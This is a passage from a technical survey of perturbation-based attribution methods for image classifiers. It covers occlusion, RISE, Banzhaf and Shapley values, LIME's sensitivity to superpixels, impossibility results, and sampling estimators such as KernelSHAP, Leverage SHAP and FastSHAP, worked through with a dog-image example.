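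The remedy is to subtract the average score of the masks that hide the region. Covert and colleagues point out that the result is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists developed to measure a voter's power. It equals the change in the output from adding region i, averaged over all sets of the other regions:

B(i) = (1 / 2^(d−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of regions and S runs over all sets of regions that don't include i. The average is 0.425 with A visible and 0.05 with A hidden, so A's Banzhaf value is 0.375. D now correctly gets zero.

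| Region | Hidden alone (occlusion) | Shown alone | RISE | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2375 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.4125 | 0.925 |

When every mask is equally likely, a region's RISE score is the overall average plus half its Banzhaf value. The two methods therefore rank regions in the same order and get the same result on any test that uses only the ranking. The difference between their scores matters when someone interprets the values themselves or wants to know which regions lower the class score.

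The Banzhaf value also handles the two dogs better. The output is always 1 when E is visible and averages 0.5 when E is hidden, so each dog gets 0.5. This works because a quarter of the masks hide both dogs. With ten interchangeable dogs, a random mask would hide all nine others only once in 512 times, and each dog's value would fall to about 0.002. Random masking therefore detects redundancy among a few regions but still misses it among many. Dividing the same evidence into more regions makes this worse.

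The Banzhaf values in the table add up to 0.925, not 1.0, because each member of a set of k regions receives the set's joint effect divided by 2^(k−1). The two halves of the face together receive all of their 0.6, but the three members of {A, B, C} together receive only three quarters of their 0.3. Ten regions with a joint effect would together receive about 2% of it.

Covert and colleagues describe a compensating property called 2-efficiency, which means that when two regions are merged, the new region's Banzhaf value is the sum of the original two. Treating the dog's face as a single region gives it a value of 0.75, which is 0.375 + 0.375. But merging also raises the ball's value from 0.175 to 0.25, because a random mask now leaves the complete face visible half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The ball's score therefore depends on how the rest of the image is divided.

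Real images have too many possible masks to average over, so both RISE scores and Banzhaf values contain sampling noise. In the dog example, the estimate for D would typically miss zero by about 0.07 with 100 random masks and by about 0.01 with 4,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues show several maps in which RISE highlights patches of background, and attribute this partly to the limited number of masks. RISE can also be too slow to be practical. Danese and colleagues' run on a complete lymph-node slide with billions of pixels took nearly eleven hours.

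### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also uses random masks, but it fits a simple model to all the masked scores together. For an image, Ribeiro and colleagues first divide it into superpixels. They then make random copies with some superpixels greyed out, run the classifier on each copy, and look for a base value b₀ and one weight bᵢ per superpixel that minimise

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − b₀ − Σ bᵢ)²

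The outer sum runs over the sampled masks, and the inner sum over the superpixels visible in S. The factor π(S) is larger for copies more similar to the original image, so the fit concentrates on the model's behaviour near that image. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of superpixels with nonzero weight to a fixed number, ten in their main image example. In that example, a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard.

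Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw the LIME explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a simple shortcut. But snow fills large areas of a photograph, so almost any division into superpixels would have isolated some of it.

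Depending on the choice of π, LIME can produce the same scores as the other methods. Covert and colleagues show that if the fit uses every mask with equal weight and no limit on the number of regions, the weights bᵢ are the Banzhaf values. If only the complete image and the copies with one hidden region count, the weights are the occlusion scores. KernelSHAP uses another choice of π, which produces Shapley values. Making the closeness factor narrower therefore moves LIME away from the Banzhaf value and towards occlusion, which doesn't account for redundancy between regions.

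The fit also reveals how much a list of scores leaves out. With equal weights in the dog example, the best fit is

−0.225 + 0.375 for A + 0.375 for B + 0.175 for C

The fit predicts 0.7 for the complete image, where the true score is 1.0, and 0.15 for half a face, where the true score is 0. It explains about two thirds of the variation among the sixteen scores. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting this accuracy with the explanation, because there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is strongly non-linear even near the image. They add that no set of superpixels can explain some behaviour, such as that of a classifier that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

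LIME needs enough masks for the number of weights it fits. In Pihlgren and Främling's comparison, its quality score with 50 random masks was 6.8, while RISE's was 16.0. With 49 regions and a base value, LIME has 50 unknowns to fit to 50 data points, so it can reproduce the scores exactly without learning anything general. With 400 masks, LIME scored 24.1 and RISE 22.9, and with the largest number of masks the two were almost equal.

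### How superpixels change LIME's answer

Since LIME samples its masks at random, running it twice on the same image gives different weights. With enough masks, the difference can be small. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with each image's superpixels held fixed. Agreement between runs on the ranking of the top ten superpixels averaged 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

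Bansal and colleagues varied LIME's settings one at a time and found that changing the number of superpixels moved its average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the random seed. The ratio exaggerates the difference for a single explanation, because averaging over many images hides much of the variation from the seed. Pihlgren and Främling similarly found that how they divided the image and smoothed the scores affected quality more than whether they used the formula from LIME, RISE or one of three other methods.

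In an early study of this problem, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) used microscope images of blood cells infected with malaria. They ran LIME with four segmentation algorithms on 85 images that the network had classified correctly, and compared the top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the sign of infection. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

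| Segmentation algorithm | Mean overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The network was the same throughout, so the differences come from the segmentation. However, the overlap measures whether an explanation matches a person's expectation, which may differ from what the network uses. Schallner and colleagues also tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap. The table is therefore good evidence that LIME's explanations depend on the superpixels, but weak evidence about which algorithm is most faithful.

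Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied a case where the choice of regions could hide a shortcut. Their network sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms, and earlier work had found that networks trained on the same dataset often rely on printed identification codes. They compared ordinary superpixels with boxes that a text-recognition program drew around each piece of text. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC superpixels ranked the code among the top five only 5 times, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a code with the blank paper around it because the code is small.

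Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages using the text boxes' result, which favours the boxes, and they don't report how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed. The direction of the result is still plausible, given the known shortcut. They also measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of regions. The average rank correlation was 0.43 for Quick-Shift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a plain 4-by-4 grid. The grid probably did best because LIME had only 16 weights to estimate, but it could not separate a small code from the rest of its square.

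## The Shapley value of an image region

Like the Banzhaf value, the Shapley value averages a region's effect over many masks, but it weights the masks so that the scores add up to the model's output, which neither Banzhaf values nor occlusion scores do. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game, in which each set S of players can earn an amount v(S) together. For an image, the players are the regions and the payoff is the masked score. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes other uses, such as measuring how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy.

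### Revealing the regions in every order

Start with a fully masked image and reveal the regions one at a time. Each region receives the change in the score at the moment it appears. This amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(regions before i, plus i) − v(regions before i)]

Here n is the number of regions and the sum runs over all n! orders. In the dog example, the background D never changes the score, so the six orders of A, B and C are enough.

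| Order | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The half of the face that comes second completes the face and receives the 0.6 for it. If the ball is already visible, that half also receives the 0.3 for the face with the ball.

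Many orders place the same set S before region i. The members of S can come in |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 regions can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Counting each set once gives a second formula for the same value:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't include i. With three regions, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single region and 1/3 for the pair. For A, this gives 0 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0 × 1/6 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, as before.

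The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, 1/n. The Banzhaf value instead weights every set equally, so medium-sized sets dominate because there are more of them. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare the two weightings for eight players. Sets of three or four other players have about 55% of the weight in the Banzhaf value but only 25% in the Shapley value. For an image of 196 patches, about a tenth of the Shapley value's weight falls on masks that hide at least 90% of the image. Masks that hide each patch with probability 1/2, as in the Banzhaf value, almost never hide that much. The Shapley value therefore depends more than the Banzhaf value on how the network responds to nearly empty images.

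### Four axioms

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four axioms for every possible table of scores.

| Axiom | What it requires | In the dog example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values add up to v(all) − v(none) | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Symmetry | Two regions that make the same difference to every set of other regions get the same value | A and B both get 0.4 |
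| Dummy | A region that never changes the score gets zero | D gets 0 |
| Linearity | If the masked score is a weighted sum of two other scores, so are the values | The values for the three terms can be worked out separately and added |

Efficiency means that the regions' values add up to the difference between the model's score for an image and its score for the fully masked version. If a photograph scores 0.9 for "dog" and a plain grey image scores 0.3, the values sum to 0.6. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that this comparison may not be the one a user has in mind. A user who asks why a network predicted "pomeranian" probably wants to know why it didn't predict another breed, not how it scores a grey image.

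Symmetry requires equal values only for regions that affect the score equally, so two identical patches of grass can have different values if the network treats their positions differently. The dummy axiom rules out RISE scores, which are positive even for background that the network doesn't use. Linearity means that when a system averages the scores of two networks, a region's value for the system is the average of its values for each network. It does not let us convert values for a logit into values for a probability, because softmax is not linear.

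Occlusion scores and Banzhaf values satisfy the last three axioms and fail only efficiency.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made this kind of theorem the main argument for using Shapley values in explanation. They consider all methods that, like LIME, approximate the output by a base value plus one number for each visible feature. They require the sum to match the output on the complete input, and absent features to get zero. Their third condition, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every setting. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. With any other method of this type, the scores may not add up, or they can fall when the model relies on a feature more. The theorem does not determine which replacement rule to use.

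### Equal shares of every joint effect

The proof of Shapley's theorem, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, also shows how the value treats joint effects. Take a model that returns 1 if every region in a set T is visible and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to the regions outside T. Symmetry gives equal values to those inside, and efficiency makes these add up to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|. Because every table of scores that starts at zero is a sum of such terms weighted by the joint effects I(T), linearity settles the general case:

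φ(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|

The sum runs over all sets T that contain i. Averaging over orders gives the same result, because a joint effect appears when the last member of its set appears, and each member comes last equally often. In the dog example, A gets 0.6/2 + 0.3/3 = 0.4, and C gets 0.1 + 0.3/3 = 0.2.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that the equal split also holds for OR effects, which appear as soon as any one region of a set is visible. The image with two interchangeable dogs has an OR effect of 1. The first dog revealed gets all of it, so each dog gets 0.5 on average across orderings.

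Attributions can add up to the model's output without dividing a joint effect equally among the regions that produce it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that fourteen methods differ in how they divide such effects. In one of its examples, a term in a face-recognition model multiplies the square of an eye variable by a nose variable and a mouth variable. The Shapley value gives each of the three a third. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the image, divides the term in proportion to the exponents, so the eye gets half and the others a quarter each. Both add up to the whole effect. The equal split makes sense if a region can only be visible or hidden, because hiding any one of the three then removes the entire term.

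### Occlusion as a single term

The occlusion score is the change in the second formula when S contains all the other regions. Its weight in the Shapley value is 1/n, or 1/196 for an image of 196 patches. Naudot and colleagues call it the counterfactual value, because it measures the effect of removing one player and keeping all the others.

Occlusion gives every member of a set the whole joint effect, where the Shapley value gives each member an equal share. The difference between the two scores is therefore

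occlusion(i) − φ(i) = Σ (1 − 1/|T|) × I(T)

For A, this is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5, which is the gap between 0.9 and 0.4.

| Region | Occlusion | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, half of the face | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| C, the ball | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| D, the background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of two interchangeable dogs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each of ten interchangeable dogs | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

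Of the three, only the Shapley value still divides the full output among ten interchangeable dogs. But each dog's share shrinks as the number of dogs grows, so many small values in a map may come from strong but redundant evidence.

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value that is unbiased when the hidden features are independent of the others. The dog example contradicts this. The gap of 0.5 comes from joint effects in the model and would remain even if the features were independent, because with a fixed grey fill the masked scores don't depend on whether faces and balls tend to appear together in the data.

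A model from Kumar and colleagues shows this for marginal and conditional removal, which agree when features are independent. The model multiplies d independent inputs, each with a mean of zero. The expected output is zero unless every input is known, so each input has a Shapley value of f(x)/d. Each input's occlusion score is f(x), which is d times as large. So even when features are independent, occlusion matches the Shapley value only if the region's joint effects are absent or happen to cancel.

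### What a fair division leaves out

Very different models can have the same Shapley values, as the product and the average of two inputs do. The table adds a third model, which returns 1 if either region is present. All three return 1 for the complete image.

| Model | Shapley values | Occlusion scores | Output after hiding one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions are necessary | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
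| Each region adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either region is enough | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

Occlusion scores tell the three models apart, even though they divide the output badly.

A Shapley value of zero can also mislead, because the region may still affect the score. Suppose a region adds 0.3 by itself and has a joint effect of −0.6 with another region. Its Shapley value is 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0, but hiding it in the complete image raises the score by 0.3. The dummy axiom guarantees that an unused region gets zero, but the converse doesn't hold. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found this mistake in a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

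Kumar and colleagues give an example of a wrong "what if" inference. A model with one input returns 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, its maximum, so the input's Shapley value at that point is 2. Increasing x because this value is positive would lower the output. Similarly, a positive value for a patch does not mean that making the patch brighter or larger would raise the score.

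They also argue that people prefer some causes to others when explaining an event. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People tend to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. The example is only a partial objection to the Shapley value, which matches this preference when the beetle has both mutations, giving the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. If the beetle has only one mutation, the temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, so the scores don't reflect the preference.

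The same numbers illustrate another of their objections, about the choice of players. Suppose the expected output is 1 if the visible regions reveal the contents of both A and B, and 0 otherwise. A and B then get 1/2 each. If we add a region C that always carries the same information as B, and use conditional removal, A's value rises to 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each, although the model's behaviour on real images has not changed. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so this problem is hard to avoid when regions are small.

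One reply is to give up symmetry. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a redundant copy of a feature gets no credit if it is known to be caused by the original. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior causal knowledge a serious limitation. It is a greater problem for images because there is rarely a reason to call one patch the cause of another.

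Kumar and colleagues also question linearity, which game theorists have described as "mathematically convenient". Without linearity, a rule could give zero to dummy regions and divide the output equally among all the others. In the dog example, A, B and C would get a third each. Linearity excludes this rule, but for a product of independent inputs the Shapley value still gives equal shares, even if one input is far larger than the rest. This matters less in masked images than in tables of numbers, because a region is either visible or hidden and has no magnitude for the score to reflect.

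### Impossibility results and replies

Bilodeau and colleagues turned such examples into a general theorem. It covers every attribution method that satisfies efficiency and a weak form of linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to small changes in a feature, such as "rises" and "falls". The theorem states that

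specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the second. Guessing by coin toss already makes the two add up to 1.

We can see why with a one-input model, where efficiency makes the attribution equal to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. We can keep the model unchanged near x and alter it far away until this difference takes any value. A model that rises near x and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution. The proof applies to classes of models flexible enough to allow such changes, which include neural networks but not linear models. The theorem also extends to groups of features, so grouping alone does not avoid the problem.

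This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each and changing single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, and on images plain gradients and LIME did too. But the image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they provide little evidence about regions large enough to show part of an object.

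Hiding a region is also a much larger change than those the theorem covers. The three models in the table above show that Shapley values can fail for larger changes too. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. If the question is what happens when a particular region disappears, one extra run answers it and gives the occlusion score.

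You et al. point out that their lower bound on the error of single-feature scores already holds for a simple function with one group of interacting features, and that it comes with a positive result for groups. Their bound concerns how well a sum of scores can reproduce the masked outputs, whereas the result of Bilodeau et al. concerns what a user can infer about unseen changes.

Another criticism uses a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with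 any number of variables.

An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least one of two switches is on, and the first is on and the second is off. The first guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. If a hidden switch is on half the time, the expected output is 0.75 with both hidden, 1 with only the first visible and 0.5 with only the second visible. Revealing the second switch changes the expected output by −0.25 if the first is hidden and by 0 if it is visible, so the second switch's Shapley value is the average, −0.125. This value is reasonable if the question is how learning a switch's state changes the expected output, since learning that the second is off makes an output of 1 less likely. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the calculation includes sets of features that it should leave out. Either way, ranking features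 by Shapley value is a poor way to find those that guarantee a prediction.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) offer a partial defence in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. Exact SHAP values are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, but informative if the tree is shallow. They conclude that the explanation algorithms are not at fault, and that no explanation of single predictions can reliably describe an arbitrarily complex model. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they see less of a problem when people use explanations to explore data or debug code. Finding a shortcut in an image classifier is such a task, because the user can check each suspicion by running the model again.

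Defenders can also reply that any list with one number per region must lose information. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) recall in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that among all lists that add up to the output, the Shapley values minimise a particular weighted squared error over all masks. Interaction indices keep more of the information by also scoring sets of regions. A complete list for n regions has about 2ⁿ entries, so users usually stop at pairs. For 196 patches, scoring single patches and pairs already takes 19,306 numbers.

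## The cost of Shapley values on images and how they are estimated

Computing exact Shapley values for n regions takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, one for each possible mask. The table assumes 1,000 runs per second.

| Regions | Masks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 16 | 65,536 | about 1 minute |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
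| 196 | about 10⁵⁹ | about 10⁴⁸ years |

Exact values are therefore practical to compute for a 4 by 4 grid but not for the 196 patches of a vision transformer. For finer divisions, a user has to estimate the values from a sample of masks. The quality of the estimate depends on how many times the user can run the model and how well the estimation method uses those runs.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, averages each region's contributions over m random orders instead of all n!. One pass through an order takes n + 1 model runs, or 197 for 196 patches. The fully masked image and the complete image are the same in every pass, so each later pass needs only n − 1 new runs.

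The estimate is correct on average, and even a single pass satisfies efficiency and the dummy axiom exactly. In the dog example, the estimate for the background D is 0 after one pass.

The other estimates are noisy. A's contribution varies from 0 to 0.9 across orders, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 around the true value of 0.4. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The typical error for A is 0.04 after 100 passes and 0.004 after 10,000.

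Permutation sampling also makes poor use of each run. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) points out that each masked score helps to estimate at most two Shapley values. In a pass, these belong to the region that has just appeared and the region that appears next. The score isn't used to estimate the values of the other 194 patches.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every masked score to estimate every region's value. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the scores of masked images. It looks for the values φᵢ that minimise

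Σ μ(S) × (v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over all sets S except the empty set and the complete one, and the inner sum over the regions in S. The weight μ(S), called the Shapley kernel, depends only on the size of the set:

μ(S) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|))

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty and complete sets, the formula divides by zero, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match their scores exactly. The values φᵢ must therefore add up to v(all) − v(none), which is the efficiency constraint. A program can use this constraint to eliminate one unknown, or replace the infinite weights with a large number such as a million, as Olsen and Jullum (2024) describe in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*.

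With four regions, the weights are as follows.

| Regions visible | Number of sets | Weight of each set | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Very small and very large sets get the most weight because they show most clearly what one region does alone or what the image loses without it. In the dog example, the best fit with these weights gives the Shapley values, which are 0.4 each for A and B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D. The fit is still poor for many masks. It predicts 0.4 for half a face and 0.8 for the face alone, but the true scores are 0 and 0.6.

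Fitting all the masks would still take 2ⁿ runs. KernelSHAP instead draws masks at random, with probabilities proportional to μ(S), and fits only those. It needs about as many masks as regions for the fit to have a unique solution. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws show only one patch or hide only one.

### Bias, variance and paired masks

Estimates fitted to a sample of masks could be biased (wrong on average) as well as noisy. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, tested this by building a provably unbiased version. The fit depends on how often each pair of regions appears together in the masks. KernelSHAP estimates this frequency from the sample, while their version uses the exact value. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that almost all of KernelSHAP's error came from variance rather than bias.

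KernelSHAP also had much lower variance than the unbiased version, which needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same error on four datasets. Covert and Lee therefore recommend the original, although its theory is harder. KernelSHAP's variance is probably lower because the errors in the sampled frequencies and the sampled scores partly cancel.

For the unbiased version, they prove that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and they observed the same for KernelSHAP. This lets a program estimate its error while it runs. They suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of any estimate is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. On an image, the strongest patches determine that gap, so a map can pass the test while the values of many weak patches are still mostly noise.

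Covert and Lee's most useful improvement is to pair each mask with its complement, which shows exactly the regions that the mask hides. Paired sampling reached the same accuracy with about nine times fewer samples on average. None of the four datasets contained images, but a short calculation suggests why the method should help on images too.

Let S′ be the complement of S, and let V be v(all) − v(none). The fitted values must add up to V, so the fitted sum for S′ is V minus the fitted sum for S. The best compromise between the two masked scores is

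sum of φᵢ over S = (V + v(S) − v(S′)) / 2

The fit depends only on the difference between the two scores. A joint effect of size I between two regions adds I to this difference if both regions are in S, subtracts I if both are in S′, and adds nothing if the mask separates them. Separate contributions of I/2 from each region would change the difference by the same amount in all three cases. The fit therefore gives each region its correct half of every pair's joint effect, with no sampling noise from that effect.

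In the dog example, this removes the noise from the 0.6 that A and B produce together and leaves only the noise from the 0.3 that A, B and C produce together. More generally, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the sample contains enough different masks, paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as a fit that also includes a separate term for every pair of regions.

### Newer estimators

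Later work improves how the masks are drawn, how they are weighted, or what is fitted to their scores. Standard KernelSHAP may draw the same mask several times and weight it by how often it was drawn. Two masks that keep the same number of regions should have equal weights, but their weights differ by chance. Olsen and Jullum replace these random weights with fixed ones.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change the sampling probabilities instead. A leverage score measures how much a single data point can influence a fit. They prove that the leverage score of a set S in this problem is 1/C(n, |S|). Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a set size uniformly from 1 to n − 1, then a random set of that size. With 196 patches, the share of masks that show or hide just one patch falls from 17% to 1%.

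Musco and Witter also prove how many runs are enough. If the number of runs is proportional to n log n + n/ε, then with high probability

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε × γ × ‖φ‖²

Here φ̂ is the list of estimated Shapley values, φ is the list of true ones, and γ measures how badly the true values fit the masked scores. γ is zero when there are no joint effects and about 4 in the dog example. Shapley values are therefore hardest to estimate for the models whose masked scores they fit worst.

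Witter and colleagues fit decision trees to the sampled scores, because exact Shapley values are fast to calculate for trees. They then use the same samples to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the model's scores and the trees' predictions, and add these to the trees' Shapley values. With 40 runs per feature, the error was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling and 6.5 times lower than for KernelSHAP. With very few runs, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

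PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, adds terms for pairs, triples or larger sets of regions to KernelSHAP's sum. It then divides each term equally among the regions in that set. Paired masks already account for pairs, so PolySHAP has a practical advantage only when it includes triples.

| Estimator | Measured gain | Tested on images by its authors |
|---|---|---|
| Paired KernelSHAP | about 9 times fewer samples than KernelSHAP | no |
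| Fixed weights | 5% to 50% fewer runs than the SHAP library's KernelSHAP | no |
| Leverage SHAP | about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP | no |
| Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo | 3.4 times lower error than Leverage SHAP | no |
| PolySHAP with triples | lower error than paired KernelSHAP | yes, with 9 to 16 regions |

The errors for Leverage SHAP and the regression-adjusted method are squared, so the gains look larger than they are. A squared error 3.4 times lower means a typical value is about 1.8 times closer to the truth. Since the squared error of a sampling method falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs, the same gain would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many runs. The comparison may also favour the regression-adjusted method, because on the larger datasets the explained model was itself a collection of decision trees.

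Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on a ResNet with 14 superpixels and on vision transformers with images divided into 9 or 16 large patches. They used so few regions because they needed the exact Shapley values for comparison. Terms for larger sets of regions helped on these images, but at this scale the exact values can be calculated with at most 65,536 runs of the model. They single out PolySHAP with triples as the most accurate method on five datasets, all of them tabular.

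It is also unclear how PolySHAP would help with finer divisions. A fit with all pairs and triples has 696 unknowns for 16 regions but about 1.26 million for 196 patches, and the method needs more masks than unknowns. PolySHAP can use only some of the triples instead, but the gains were modest on datasets with 60 or more features.

### Using only nearby regions

These estimators ignore an image's spatial structure. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses it to reduce the number of masks. L-Shapley calculates a region's Shapley value as if the region and its neighbours were the only players, and hides the rest of the image. C-Shapley uses only connected sets of neighbours, which saves more runs when the neighbourhoods are large.

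On a 14 by 14 grid, if a patch's neighbours are the four patches that share a side with it, L-Shapley needs at most 2⁵ = 32 masks per patch, or 6,272 for the whole image. If the neighbourhood also includes patches two steps away, it has 13 members, and the limit rises to 2¹³ = 8,192 masks per patch, or 1.6 million for the whole image.

Using only neighbouring regions reduces computation, but it assumes that distant regions have little joint effect. In one layout of the dog example, the two halves of the face, A and B, are side by side at the top, with the ball C below A and the background D below B. The neighbours of A are B and C, so A gets its correct value of 0.4. But B and C are not neighbours, so B gets only 0.3 and C gets 0.1. The four values add up to 0.8, and A and B no longer have equal scores.

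With four neighbours, every mask also hides at least 191 of the 196 patches, so the scores depend heavily on how the network responds to a nearly empty image. A network with missingness bias could give misleading values even if distant regions had no joint effects.

### Training a network to predict the values

A user who wants to explain many images can also do most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the explainer, which takes an image and returns an estimated Shapley value for every region. Training doesn't require true Shapley values. Each step picks an image and a random mask, compares the masked score with the sum of the explainer's values for the visible regions, and adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference. The masks follow KernelSHAP's weights, so a perfect explainer would return the Shapley values.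 After training, explaining an image takes a single run of the explainer.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) applied this idea to vision transformers with 196 patches in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They first trained the classifier to cope with randomly hidden patches, which reduces missingness bias. They also prove a limit on the explainer's average error:

average of ‖φ̂ − φ‖ ≤ √(2 × H × (L − L*))

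L is the explainer's average loss, L* is the lowest possible loss, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1). For 196 patches, 2H is about 11.7. If the loss is 0.001 above its minimum, the bound allows an error of 0.11 for the whole list, or about 0.008 per patch. That is larger than the 0.005 each patch would get if an output of 1 were divided equally. The user also can't calculate L − L* from the training loss, because joint effects keep L* above zero by an unknown amount.

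Training the explainer saves computation only if it is used on enough images. If training took 20 million runs of the classifier, and KernelSHAP needed 20,000 runs per image, the explainer would start to save computation after 1,000 images. Each new classifier requires a new explainer. More runs also reduce a sampling method's error on a single image, while the explainer always returns the same estimate. The explainer may also be least reliable on unusual images, which are often the ones a user most wants to check.

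### Fine maps without groups

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, July 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an image doesn't have to be divided into a few large regions. The method scores each of the three colour values of every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, so one pass of permutation sampling takes 150,529 runs of the model.

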